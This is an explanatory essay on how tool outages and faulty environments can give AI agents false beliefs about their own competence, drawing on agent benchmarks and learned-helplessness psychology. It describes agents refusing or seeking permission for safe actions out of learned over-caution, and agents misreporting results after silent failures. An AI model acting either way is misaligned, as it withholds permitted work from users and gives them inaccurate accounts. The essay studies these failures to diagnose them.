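# How tool failures and hostile environments can give AI agents false beliefs about their own abilities

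## How tools fail an agent and what it can conclude

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing actions and reading their results. Most of these actions are tool calls, which are requests to outside software such as a search service, a database or a command line. A tool call can fail because of a fault unrelated to the agent or because the agent misused a working tool, and the agent may see much the same text in either case. An agent that misjudges the cause can form a false belief about its own abilities, what it is allowed to do, or the state of the world, and it can keep acting on that belief after the fault has cleared.

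An agent compiling a report on battery recycling in Europe sends a query to a search service at 10:02. The service went down at 10:00 and will come back at 10:40, but the agent can't know either time. It gets an error, rewords the query, gets another error, tries the original wording again and gets a third. As far as the agent can tell, the service may be down for a minute or for the day, the queries may be malformed, or the account may have lost access. It has to decide which explanation to believe and whether to wait, try another source, write from what the model learned in training, tell the user, or abandon the report.

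### The loop and the harness

To use a tool such as a search service, a language model writes out a tool call. The software around the model, called the harness, runs the call, adds the result to a record of the task so far, and passes the record back to the model, which picks its next action. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) calls the full sequence of reasoning, actions and observations the agent's trajectory. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) points out that the model sees a tool failure only as text in its history.

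The harness therefore affects what evidence an agent has about tool failures. Some harnesses flag failed results, some retry the tool automatically, and some delete old results to save space. An agent may see three errors when the tool was tried more than three times, and it may see no sign of an outage if a retry succeeded.

### Kinds of failure

Most web services report outcomes with three-digit HTTP status codes. A code of 200 means success, codes in the 400s mean a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s mean a problem with the server. The search service might return the following response for each common fault.

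| Fault | Sample message | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | "Request timed out after 30 s" | Whether the service carried out the request anyway |
| Rate limit | "429 Too Many Requests" | Whose traffic used up the quota |
| Server error | "503 Service Unavailable" | How long the fault will last |
| Expired credentials | "401 Unauthorized: token expired" | Whether the agent can get a new token |
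| Changed schema (the format of a tool's inputs and outputs) | "400 Bad Request: unknown field 'query'" | Whether the documentation is stale or the agent misread it |
| Permission denied | "403 Forbidden" | Whether someone set the limit on purpose |
| Plausible but wrong answer | "200 OK, results: none" | Whether anything failed |

An HTTP status code doesn't reliably show whether the agent or the service caused an error. An agent can follow the documentation exactly and still get a 400, which indicates a client error, because the service renamed a field last week. A malformed query from the agent can also crash a badly written server and return a 500, which indicates a server error.

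An agent also can't tell from the codes how long a fault will last. Engineers distinguish transient faults, which clear on a later try, from persistent ones, which last for the whole task. The distinction depends on the agent's deadline, so the forty-minute outage is transient for an agent with all afternoon but persistent for one that must deliver at 10:15.

Woo and colleagues sort errors by the right next action instead. After a dropped connection the agent should repeat the call, after an error about an empty argument it should change the call, and after a permission denial it should stop and tell the user. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response. Repeating a call after a timeout can also be wrong, because a timeout alone does not prove that the action failed.

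*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) is about that gap between what the agent sees and what happened on the server. One of its test tasks requires the agent to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. If the message goes out but the confirmation gets lost, an agent that simply retries will send a second one. The paper also describes updates that take effect but do not show up immediately, so an agent that checks its work sees the old state and concludes that it failed. Repeating a search after such a mistake does little harm, but repeating a payment can charge someone twice.

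Wrong answers are harder still for an agent to handle, because there is no error to react to. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) records a case on ServiceNow, a platform for managing IT support. An agent that needed to act as another user sent a request to an address that looked right and received a 200, the status code for success. Nothing had changed, because the feature depended on browser cookies that the agent did not have. *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem that an agent cannot directly see whether a returned value is stale or whether an exception is temporary.

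### Environment failures and agent errors

An environment failure is one that a fully competent agent would also have met if it had taken the same action. An agent error is a failure caused by the agent's own choice, such as a wrong argument or a misread result. The 503 at 10:02 was an environment failure. *LiveAgentBench* (2026) contains similarly clear cases, in which agents planned the steps correctly but failed because a website had shut down or a tool could not read an audio or video file.

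The test judges one action at a time, so it can miss the effect of the agent's earlier actions. Suppose the agent sends forty searches in ten seconds and the next one returns a 429 rate-limit error. Any agent sending that query at that moment would have got the same reply, so the test counts this as an environment failure, even though the agent's own burst used up the quota. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on monitoring data from more than a thousand of the company's customers, describes the same pattern in production, where long-running agent loops hit a limit and then add to the load by retrying.

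Memory limits can also make it unclear whether the agent or its environment caused a failure. *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (Gian Segato, Anthropic, 2026) describes a statistics task on which some models begin by installing large data-science packages. This works when there is plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the machine runs out during the installation, before the agent has attempted the problem. Any agent running the same install command would have failed there, but a perfect agent might have noticed the limit and written the mathematics from scratch.

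An agent can also mistake a fault elsewhere for its own error. Tian and colleagues include faults in which the agent makes the correct call, but software between the agent and the tool drops or renames an argument. The resulting missing-argument error looks exactly like one the agent caused.

*InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate and repair computing infrastructure, uses timing and cause to decide which failures count against the agent. A setup failure before the agent starts leads to a retry without penalty. Once the agent is working, any damage it does to its own network connections counts against it, so it cannot get a second attempt by breaking its environment. This rule is sensible for a grader, who can reconstruct what happened, but an agent in the middle of the task has only its trajectory to go on.

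### How much failure comes from the environment

Published figures run from under 1% to around 40%, mostly because they count different things.

Evaluators can count the runs that infrastructure errors spoil. Segato ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, under six resource settings with the same model, harness and tasks. Infrastructure errors affected 5.8% of tasks under strict limits, 2.1% with three times the specified resources and 0.5% with no cap. The success rate rose 6 percentage points from strict limits to no cap, with nearly 4 of those points coming between three times the specified resources and no cap. The change in success rate from strict limits to three times the resources was small enough to be noise, probably because most runs that crashed under strict limits would have failed anyway.

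Other setups are less reliable. In *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues had to discard roughly 27% of trials on the same benchmark family because of problems such as sandbox crashes, login errors and interruptions at the model provider. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), the harness failed before the agent could attempt the task in 2.5% to 5.5% of cases across models, and in as many as 21.5% for third-party agents. Failures this early distort scores, but the agent learns nothing from them during the task because it never sees them.

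Failure rates for individual tool calls are closer to what an agent experiences. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment-banking work, found that between 2.3% and 12% of calls failed, depending on the model. Command-line calls failed 11% of the time and file operations 0.3%. These failures include both environment failures and agent errors, such as crashes in the agent's own scripts, and the agents recovered from most of them. In live deployments, Datadog measured failures in calls to language models rather than tools, and found that 5% failed in February 2026 and 2% in March. Rate limits caused 60% of the February failures and almost a third of the March ones.

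Two studies of coding agents attributed a minority of failures to the environment. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) had human annotators identify the decisive error in 1,184 failed runs. They traced 9.4% to the environment or to causes outside their scheme, 32.8% to missing knowledge or skill, and 57.9% to the agent misusing information it had. The 9.4% is probably an underestimate, because 1,197 of the 5,040 planned runs had already dropped out after ending abnormally or never finishing, mainly because of infrastructure and harness problems. *Wink* (2026), a study of how to get misbehaving coding agents back on track, attributed 19% of the runs that did not recover to mechanical failures of tools or programming environments.

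*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) analyzed agent logs and found at least one environmental barrier, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. These barriers did not necessarily cause the failures. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* found that API errors on ServiceNow were about as common in successful tasks as in failed ones, which suggests that agents generally get past them.

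The looser count is arguably more relevant to false beliefs, since an agent can draw a wrong lesson from a failure that it survives. Such failures are common. On two of the benchmarks in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded. Most of these figures describe models from 2025 and early 2026, and the infrastructure is improving as well. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Segato's method to recalibrate time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, and report fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0.

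### Four mistaken conclusions

An error can affect two of an agent's estimates. Its competence estimate is the probability, which it states or acts on, that it will succeed at a task when its tools work. Its reliability estimate is the probability that a tool works when the agent calls it correctly. The agent's attribution, meaning the cause it assigns to a failure, determines which estimate should change. An agent can get this wrong in at least four ways.

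The agent may conclude, "I cannot do this." It reads the three 503s as evidence that it is bad at research and gives up on the report, or puts in less effort once the service is back. The reduced effort is learned helplessness if it results from earlier outcomes that no action could change. Zhao and colleagues describe a real misreading of this sort. An agent had to create a shared directory and a user group, and it put "sudo", which runs a command with administrator rights, in front of its commands. The reply was "sudo: not found", which means only that the program is not installed. The agent decided that it lacked permission and built the directory in the wrong place. Its second attempt had joined two commands so that the one with sudo would run only if the directory command succeeded, so the error was evidence that the directory already existed.

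A failure is weak evidence that an agent can't do a task, even when the agent itself caused the failure. Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, examined 2,286 model-task pairs, each run three times under identical conditions. In 22.5% of the pairs, the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

The agent may conclude, "I should not try this." It may remain confident that it could search, but it treats searching as forbidden or dangerous, and at 11:00 it is still asking the user's permission before each query. In learned over-caution, earlier bad outcomes cause an agent to avoid, refuse or ask permission for actions that are safe and useful. Needless refusals also have other causes. The failure categories in *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) include agents that block valid actions because they misapply a rule of the job, with no earlier failure involved.

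An agent can mistake its own error for a broken tool. Suppose a search service recovers from an outage at 10:45. The agent then sends a query with an impossible date range, gets a 400 error and notes that search is still down. The query caused the error, but the agent has no reason to fix it while it blames the service. Blaming the tool is more plausible for some tools than others. In *STAGE-Claw* (2026), a benchmark of realistic computer tasks, errors in the command or script accounted for 53.3% of failed command-line calls, while every failed messaging call was a runtime error in the tool.

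When a tool fails without reporting an error, an agent can conclude that nothing is wrong. For example, a search service comes back online with half its index missing and returns an empty list, and the agent's report states that no recent rules on battery recycling exist. Such a belief can last for many steps. In a case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent tried to move into a project's directory at its second step. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place, and the first visible error came at step 23.

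### Where the lesson stays

A wrong conclusion drawn at 10:05 does harm at 11:00 only if it is preserved somewhere until then. The most immediate place is the current context, the record that the harness passes back to the model at each step. The context contains the three errors and whatever the agent wrote about them, normally until the session ends or the harness clears them.

Persistent memory, the notes an agent keeps and rereads in later sessions, lasts longer. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, an agent could save workflows and troubleshooting advice in its own directory. On ServiceNow, these notes cut the average cost of a task by 43.7% and raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points. The agent wrote most of its ServiceNow notes during the first third of the tasks and relied on them afterwards. If it had written "search service unreliable, do not use" during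 an outage early on, it could have reread that note just as easily after the outage ended.

The last carrier is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If developers train a model on the outcomes of its own runs, a faulty environment can mark good behaviour as bad. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. On one programming task, the average pass rate across agents rose from 5% to 80% after repairs, because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. On another task, the rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because a broken build had left the grader with nothing to compare answers against, so it had accepted wrong ones. These runs were evaluations, but training on the unrepaired tasks would have penalised correct work on the first task and rewarded incorrect work on the second.

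## Learned helplessness and what would count as it in an AI agent

An agent that stops searching during an outage and doesn't start again when the service recovers resembles the dogs in a well-known experiment on learned helplessness. But it is hard to establish that earlier uncontrollable outcomes caused the reduced effort, because pain or exhaustion can also make an animal try less, and an agent may give up for reasons unrelated to what it has learned.

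### The three-group experiment

Earlier work at the University of Pennsylvania had shown that dogs often failed to learn to escape electric shocks after receiving shocks they could not escape. Seligman and Maier (1967), in *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, tested whether the shocks themselves or the lack of control over them caused the failure. They used 24 dogs in three groups of eight.

Each dog in the escape group hung in a harness with a panel on either side of its head. It received 64 shocks, about 90 seconds apart, and could end each one by pressing a panel. Dogs in the yoked group received the same number of shocks in the same harness, but pressing a panel did nothing. Each yoked shock lasted as long as the corresponding shock in the escape group did on average, so the yoked dogs' shocks grew shorter as the escape dogs learned to respond faster. The remaining eight dogs received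 no shocks at this stage.

All the dogs then had ten trials in a shuttle box, which has two compartments separated by a barrier. The dogs that had been in the harness had their trials a day later. In each trial, the lights dimmed ten seconds before a shock came through the floor, and a dog could avoid or end the shock by jumping the barrier.

| Group | Trials on which the dogs escaped or avoided shock | Average time to jump | Dogs that failed at least 9 of 10 trials |
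|---|---|---|---|
| Escapable shock | 74% | 27.0 s | 0 of 8 |
| No earlier shock | 78% | 25.9 s | 1 of 8 |
| Yoked, inescapable shock | 28% | 48.2 s | 6 of 8 |

A week later the experimenters retested the six yoked dogs that had done worst, and five of them failed every trial.

The argument depends on the yoked group. If Seligman and Maier had compared only inescapable shock with no shock, then fear, injury or fatigue could have explained the difference. The escape and yoked groups received matching shocks, but only the escape dogs could stop them by pressing a panel. The escape dogs later did about as well as dogs with no earlier shocks, so shock alone was not enough to make dogs passive.

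Some effects of shock do not depend on control. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, point out that rats lose some of their preference for sugar water and run less on a wheel after both escapable and inescapable shock. Without a group that receives escapable shock, researchers could easily mistake such effects for helplessness.

The experiment had weaknesses. The groups were small, and Seligman and Maier dropped two dogs from the escape group for not learning to press the panel. That could have left the group with unusually good learners, although one of the two later escaped normally in the shuttle box and the other was too ill to test on time. Control also tends to make events more predictable, since an animal that ends a shock knows when it will end. *Dissociation in Effective Treatment and Behavioral Phenotype Between Stress-Enhanced Fear Learning*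 mentions later evidence that unpredictability, rather than lack of control, may be the underlying cause of helplessness.

A second experiment showed that earlier success could protect a dog. Nine dogs learned to jump the barrier, then received inescapable shocks in the harness, where they pressed the useless panels more than dogs without the earlier training. Back in the shuttle box, they still jumped normally. Another nine dogs first received shocks in the shuttle box that jumping did not end. These dogs were not protected, so familiarity with the box or with shock did not explain the benefit.

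Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that their actions made no difference. In terms of probability, an outcome $O$ is uncontrollable if, for every available action $A$,

$$P(O \mid A) = P(O \mid \text{not } A).$$

To find out whether an action helps, an agent needs to know what happens both when it takes the action and when it doesn't. Suppose a service comes back from an outage at 10:40, and at 10:41 the agent rewords its query and gets results. The agent may conclude that the new wording solved the problem, even though the old wording would have worked too.

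### The same effect in people

Hiroto and Seligman ran four versions of the experiment with 96 students in groups of eight (*Generality of Learned Helplessness in Man*, 1975). In two versions, students heard 45 bursts of loud tone. Some could stop the tone by pressing a button four times, while for others the button did nothing. In the other two versions, students tried to work out which feature of a pattern was the correct one. For one group, no feature was correct, and the experimenter replied "correct" or "incorrect" according to a fixed schedule.

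The students then got a solvable task, either moving a knob to stop a tone or unscrambling 20 anagrams, all scrambled in the same order. Students who had been unable to stop the earlier tone generally did worse on both tasks than students who had been able to stop it. Unsolvable patterns made students worse at stopping a tone, but the effect on anagrams was not statistically significant. Hiroto and Seligman repeated the test of unsolvable patterns on anagrams with four unsolvable problems instead of three, and found an effect. The transfer between different tasks is good evidence that the students had not merely picked up a bad motor habit. The repeat is weaker evidence, because the researchers changed the procedure after seeing a null result.

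The students in the helpless groups did not report trying any less than the others, which fits poorly with how they behaved. An agent's statement that it tried its best may be equally uninformative, so a test should count the agent's actions.

It is also unclear how far the effect spread. The students knew that both tasks belonged to the same experiment, and Hiroto and Seligman did not know whether any helplessness continued outside the laboratory.

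### What the failure is blamed on

After the unsolvable tasks, students tended to agree both that they couldn't solve the problem and that the problem couldn't be solved. The original theory did not distinguish between these two beliefs. *Learned Helplessness in Humans* (Abramson, Seligman and Teasdale, 1978) revised it to do so.

"Learned Helplessness in Humans: Critique and Reformulation" distinguishes universal from personal helplessness. A father who tries everything to save a child with leukemia and comes to believe that nobody could save the child shows universal helplessness. A student who studies hard, keeps failing and decides that he is stupid shows personal helplessness, because he thinks his classmates could pass. After a search outage, an agent might write, "No agent could get results from this service this morning," which is like the father's belief, or "Another agent could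 get results from this service, but I can't," which is like the student's.

A cause counts as internal in this theory if the person expects to do worse than relevant others, and external if the person expects those others to do just as badly. For an agent, the relevant others are presumably competent agents with the same tools and permissions, not an engineer who can restart the server.

A string of environment failures doesn't prove universal helplessness, meaning that nobody could have done the task. If a service has renamed a field, any agent that sends the old name will get an error, so the failure comes from the environment. But a competent agent might find the new name and succeed on its next call.

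Abramson and colleagues also classify causes as stable (persistent or recurrent) or unstable (short-lived), and as global (affecting many kinds of task) or specific (affecting few). Combined with the distinction between internal and external causes, this gives eight kinds of explanation, which an agent could express as follows after the outage.

| Cause | Internal | External |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and global | "I am bad at using tools." | "The tools in this environment don't work." |
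| Stable and specific | "I can't write queries that this service accepts." | "This search service has closed." |
| Unstable and global | "This session is so cluttered that I keep making mistakes." | "The whole network is down right now." |
| Unstable and specific | "I got the field name wrong in those queries." | "This search service is down for the moment." |

The last external sentence is the true one. If the agent instead believes that it is bad at using tools, it may not even try the database, which never failed. If it believes that the search service has closed, it may use the database normally but still avoid searching at 11:00. Internal explanations are not always harmful. An agent that correctly concludes "I got the field name wrong" knows exactly what to fix.

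In the theory, a person meets outcomes they can't affect, notices this, settles on a cause, and forms an expectation about the future. That expectation produces the helpless behaviour. The person's explanation of the cause only makes the expectation likely to come back. New evidence can still change the expectation, as when someone who did badly on a test learns that everybody did.

This is why Abramson and colleagues think it helps to tell subjects after these experiments that the problems had no solution. People can then replace "I'm stupid" with an explanation like "those psychologists set impossible problems", which has few implications for the rest of their lives. A status message that search was down from 10:00 to 10:40 could help an agent in the same way, if the agent reads it and connects it to the errors.

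Some experimental evidence supports the role of explanation. *Learned helplessness, depression, and the attribution of failure* reports that depressed subjects did much better on anagrams when they blamed earlier failures on the difficulty of the problems instead of their own incompetence. But blaming the environment can also lead to helplessness. Abramson and colleagues hold that people try less whether they think only they would fail (personal helplessness) or that anyone would (universal helplessness), and that only the personal kind lowers self-esteem. Blaming the problems probably helped because that explanation was also specific to those problems. An agent that decides all its tools are broken has blamed the environment, but it may still stop trying.

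### Doubting oneself and doubting the action

In *Self-efficacy*, Albert Bandura (1977) drew a related distinction that applies more directly to agents. An outcome expectancy is a person's estimate that a behaviour will lead to a certain outcome. An efficacy expectation is the person's conviction that they can carry out the behaviour successfully. Self-efficacy is the general term for this confidence in one's ability to act.

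An agent with low self-efficacy might write, "A well-formed query would find the regulations, but I can't write one." If it doubted the outcome instead, it might write, "I can write the query, but the service won't answer." Abramson and colleagues match personal helplessness to low self-efficacy combined with a belief that the right action would work, and universal helplessness to a belief that no action would work.

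Bandura argued that people who doubt their own ability need to develop competence and confidence, while people who expect no response from their surroundings need surroundings that respond. An agent that is right about an outage needs the server repaired, and practice at writing queries won't help it. The repair may not help an agent that still thinks its queries are bad.

Self-efficacy is closest to the competence estimate described in the previous section, and the expectation that a correct call will work is closest to the reliability estimate. The first match is imperfect because Bandura's efficacy expectation is about carrying out a behaviour, whereas an agent's competence estimate is about completing a task when its tools work. An agent could be sure that it can write valid queries and still doubt that it can produce a good report from the results.

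Bandura also expected repeated failures to damage confidence more if they come early, and occasional failures to damage it less once a person has a record of success. The dogs that learned to jump the barrier before receiving inescapable shocks fit this pattern. Language models would need to be tested separately for this effect, because a model processes its whole record again at every step.

### The reversal of the theory

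In 2016 Maier and Seligman reversed their original explanation. They had thought that animals start out active and learn from uncontrollable shock that action is useless. They now argued that passivity is the default response to prolonged bad events, and that animals learn that they have control.

Baratta and colleagues set out the evidence, most of it from male rats. Prolonged shock strongly activates cells that release serotonin in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem, and this activity leads to passivity and fear. If the rat can end the shock, its medial prefrontal cortex detects this control and quiets those cells.

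In one experiment, researchers silenced the prefrontal region while rats turned a wheel to end shocks. The rats learned to use the wheel as well as usual, but afterwards they were as passive as rats that had had no control. In another, researchers activated the region during inescapable shock, and the rats later escaped well even though they had never had control over the shocks. Being able to end shocks in adolescence also protected rats from the effects of inescapable shock 56 days later, when they were adults.

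The three-group result no longer shows what the animals believed, because the old and new theories predict the same scores in the shuttle box. Under the old theory, the yoked dogs did badly because they had learned that nothing they did worked. Under the new one, shock pushed both shocked groups towards passivity, and the experience of control counteracted this in the escape group. A similar pattern in AI agents would show that control mattered, but researchers would need other evidence that the agents had learned to expect failure.

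The new theory also makes it harder to assume that agents become passive by default. Language models have no brainstem, and what they do after a run of failures depends on their training and the text in their context. Small models may tend to repeat failed calls rather than become passive. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that the record of a failed call made every small model it tested more likely to write that call again.

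The time course differs too. The effects of inescapable shock in rats usually last two or three days. Baratta and colleagues attribute this to a temporary change in a serotonin receptor. An error message in an agent's context, or a note in its persistent memory, doesn't wear off like this.

According to the new theory, successes matter most when the learner can tell that its own action produced them, and this part of the theory may still offer a hint for design. Female rats turned the wheel as well as males, but control did not protect them. They appeared to learn the response as a habit, without using the brain circuits that track whether an action causes an outcome. By loose analogy, an agent may learn little about its own control from a success that came from the harness's hidden retries.

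### Four criteria for an AI agent

The claim that an AI agent has shown learned helplessness requires all of the following to be true.

1. **Uncontrollable failures.** The agent met failures that no action available to it could change.
2. **Reduced effort.** In a later situation where action works, it tries less than it would have done without those failures.
3. **Effect of control.** Its effort drops more than it does after equally many failures that its own actions could end.
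4. **Carried expectation.** The drop happens because the agent carries over an expectation that its actions will fail.

None of these conditions requires the agent to suffer or have a brain. *Learned Helplessness* (Maier and Seligman, 1976) lists motivational, cognitive and emotional effects of uncontrollable events. An agent could show the motivational effect by making fewer attempts and the cognitive effect by failing to learn from an attempt that succeeds. The yoked dogs showed something like the cognitive effect when they occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, then went back to accepting it. An agent that gets good search results at 10:50 and then goes back to avoiding search would resemble those dogs more than one that hasn't tried searching since the outage.

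Whether a failure is uncontrollable depends on the outcome in question. During the outage, no query to the failed service could return results, but the agent could still have finished its report if a second search service was available. Anyone who calls a failure uncontrollable therefore has to say which outcome they mean.

An agent that rarely succeeds may still have some control over the outcome. *Causal inference and learned helplessness* (2026) notes that people can often influence an outcome without being able to get the specific result they want, and its experiment varies controllability and the frequency of reward separately. An agent debugging a difficult program may fail thirty times even though each change affects the result. If it then gives up, it may have learned that success is rare rather than that its actions have no effect. An agent may also refuse a task without having failed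 at anything. *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models* (2025) uses "learned incapacity" only as a metaphor for refusals that come from training.

To count as learned helplessness, an agent's reduced effort has to appear after the fault is gone. Giving up too early during an outage doesn't count. Fewer tool calls don't always mean less effort, because an agent that has learned to combine three queries into one makes fewer calls and may do better work. Useful signs include abandoning the task earlier, trying fewer alternatives, or skipping a check it would normally make.

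Testing the effect of control on an AI agent requires a yoked comparison, in which two agents see equal amounts of failure and success but only one controls the outcome. One agent could get errors until it corrects a field name, while its partner gets the same errors for the same number of steps and then gets results whatever it does. The first agent must discover the fix, because otherwise its experience is much the same as its partner's.

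If both agents later try less, the cause may be the amount of error text or the space it takes up in the context. That would still be a practical problem for the people running the agent, but it would resemble the rats' loss of interest in sugar water more than helplessness.

The hardest condition to show is that the agent carries over an expectation from earlier experience. Any estimate that the agent acts on counts as an expectation here. An estimate that it has little control could plausibly lead the agent to put in less effort. *Controllability and Resource-Rational Planning* (Lieder, Goodman and Huys, 2013) uses a computational model to show that mental effort is worth more to a decision-maker that believes it has more control.

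An agent's behaviour after it learns that a service was down and has recovered can help show why it was avoiding the tool. If it goes back to using the tool normally, an expectation of failure probably caused the avoidance. If it acknowledges the recovery but still avoids the tool, something else may be responsible, although a model can also repeat a correction without using it.

### Other explanations

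An agent may give up because it is imitating people. Language models learn from human writing, including many forum threads and work logs in which someone hits the same error several times and then abandons the job. An agent's record with three errors in it may resemble the start of such an account. The agent's own earlier statements can add to the effect, since writing "I was unable to access the service" makes similar statements more likely.

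*Feedback That Backfires* gives a reason to take this seriously, even though the models it studied repeated failed actions instead of giving up. The models did read the error message, but the surface form of the failure record caused them to repeat the action. Text in the context can therefore change what an agent does without changing its beliefs about whether the action works.

A yoked comparison removes only part of this problem. Both agents see the same errors, but a record in which every fix fails and the service then recovers by itself also resembles a human story about futility, and a model could imitate the people in that story. Whether the model is imitating helplessness or has it may not matter much for its behaviour in that session. It matters for the remedy, because rewriting the record could stop the imitation without changing a belief in the model's weights.

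Instructions can produce the same behaviour as learned helplessness without any learning. A developer may tell an agent to stop after three errors, to avoid a tool that has recently failed, or to ask the user before continuing. An agent that obeys may look helpless even though it expects that another attempt would work.

Hiroto (1974) found that students escaped a noise less well when the instructions presented the task as a matter of chance instead of skill, and that exposure to noise they could not control had a similar effect. Similarly, a sentence in an agent's instructions such as "the tools here are unreliable" could lower its expectations before anything has gone wrong. The agent would in some sense have learned this belief, but from the developer and not from the failures. Researchers can check for this by giving the same instructions to an agent that has had no outage.

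Giving up can be correct. Suppose a failed search wastes 30 seconds and a successful one saves 20 minutes. Counting only time, another try is worthwhile if its chance of success is above about 2.5%. An agent may therefore have good reason to try again after a failure, but not after reading an official notice of a day-long outage. It may also be right to stop if each attempt could send a duplicate payment.

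Abramson and colleagues would call a person helpless even if the belief behind the person's passivity were true, as it was for the father in their example. For agents, it makes more sense not to count correct abstention as helplessness, because a developer would want to preserve it. The difficult cases are when search has recovered but the agent has no sign of it. Not trying is then a mistake in hindsight, but it may have been a reasonable decision at the time. It is much harder to defend if the agent could easily have checked whether search was working.

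The agent may also have been unable to do the task from the start. *Hell or High Water* (2025) found that agents could not reliably find a backup plan when a function failed, even though they received an error message that it was unavailable and that they should try another. Poor replanning is a simpler explanation than discouragement, though those runs alone could be mistaken for discouragement. Among models with public weights, those with 70 billion parameters did far better than smaller ones, which suggests that a lack of ability was at least part of the problem.

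To rule this out, researchers need to know how the same agent performs on the later task without the earlier failures. They need more than one run of each condition. Lee found that a model can succeed and fail at the same task under identical conditions, so a single failure after an outage could be chance.

In *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968) repeatedly forced passive dogs to make the movement that ended the shock, and the dogs became more likely to escape. A harness could also check an agent this way, by running one valid search and showing the agent the result. If the agent then starts searching competently by itself, it had the ability all along, though this alone would not show whether an expectation, an instruction or imitation had kept it from doing so.

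## Over-caution and why avoidance prevents its own correction

Learned over-caution differs from helplessness in what the agent believes. A helpless agent expects its query to achieve nothing, while an over-cautious agent, like the one still asking permission for every search at 11:00, thinks it could run the query but shouldn't. It thinks this because it expects harm, believes the action is off limits, or has come to prefer another option.

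Helplessness and over-caution can look identical in a log, since the agent stops searching in both cases, but they need different remedies. One successful search may be enough to get a helpless agent searching again. An agent that thinks searching is forbidden needs evidence that it is allowed, because it never doubted that the search would work. Some agents are too cautious even when nothing has gone wrong during the task, for instance because developers trained them to resist malicious instructions.

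### When caution is warranted

Caution is warranted when the expected harm of an action outweighs its expected gain. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills, and the payment service once charged the company twice for the same invoice. The agent now leaves every bill for a clerk to pay by bank transfer. If $B$ is the benefit of paying automatically, $H$ the harm of a double charge and $q$ its probability, the agent should go on paying as long as

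$$B > qH.$$

Suppose the clerk's time costs \$5 per bill and fixing a double charge costs \$50. Automatic payment is then worthwhile unless more than one payment in ten is charged twice. If the agent has seen only one double charge in 200 payments, the expected loss is about 25 cents per bill, and the agent is being over-cautious by sending bills to the clerk. If the double charge happened on the agent's second payment, the agent can't rule out a rate above 10%, so sending the next few bills to the clerk is reasonable even if the service later turns out to be fine.

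The cause matters as well as the rate. If the agent paid twice because it retried after a lost confirmation, the danger is in retrying blindly, so the agent can keep using the service if it changes how it retries. Mansoor and colleagues tested a wrapper that checks whether an action has already taken effect before repeating it. The wrapper also attaches an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the server recognise and ignore a repeated request. At the highest fault level in their simulation, the wrapper reduced the share of customer-activation runs with duplicate side effects from 72% to 20%.

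The 72% comes from agents told to retry without checking, so it measures how bad that policy is, not how often agents adopt it on their own. In a separate comparison at a medium fault level, agents succeeded in about 80% of runs when they checked and never retried, about 72% when they checked and then retried if necessary, and 58% when they retried blindly. These results justify some reluctance to repeat an uncertain payment, but giving up payments altogether would be a much larger reaction to the same evidence.

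### The hot stove effect

An agent that distrusts a good tool stops calling it, and so stops collecting the evidence that would change its mind, whereas an agent that trusts a bad tool too much keeps calling it and discovers the mistake. Denrell and March (2001) named this asymmetry the hot stove effect in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. The image is of a cat that has jumped on a hot stove and will never jump on even a cold one, as Fujikawa recalls in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*.

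Denrell and March showed that a learner which simply repeats what has worked would seem averse to risk and change, even if it had no such temperament. Their aim was to explain the same behaviour in people and organisations, which is usually attributed to temperament. The learner would drop any option that looked worse at first than it really was. This would happen most to new options and to risky ones, which are the most likely to start with a bad result.

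Trying an option less often after poor results can produce the bias, even without avoiding it completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of an option whose payoffs have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each learner tries it twice. Learners with a positive average try it ten more times, and the others try it only once more. Each learner then takes the simple average of all its payoffs. The mean of these averages is −0.14, and about 59% of them are below zero.

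Each learner handles its data normally. A learner that averages +1 after two tries collects ten more observations, which on average pull its estimate down to 1/6. A learner that averages −1 collects only one more, which on average brings its estimate up to −2/3. The extra observations therefore remove most of the effect of early good luck but much less of the effect of early bad luck. This bias fades only as learners collect more observations.

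Bayesian learners, which follow the laws of probability and allow for sample size, do better in one respect, since Denrell proves that their beliefs are correct on average. But when payoffs and prior beliefs are normally distributed, more than half of these learners still underestimate the option if they sample it less after a bad start, because better reasoning can't make up for the evidence they didn't collect.

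Nie, Tian and colleagues proved a related result for data collected from several options over many rounds in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017). Their proof assumes that a better record never makes the collector less likely to choose an option, and that the record of an option that isn't chosen doesn't affect which of the others the collector chooses. Under those conditions, the average recorded for each option is, in expectation, at or below the option's true value. It equals the true value only if the number of times the collector tries the option doesn't depend on that option's results.

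Their simplest case fits tools well. An agent tries two tools once each, then gives a third task to whichever has the better record, with ties going to the first tool. If the tools succeed with probabilities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the bias in the first tool's average is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_1(1-\mu_1)\,\mu_2.$$

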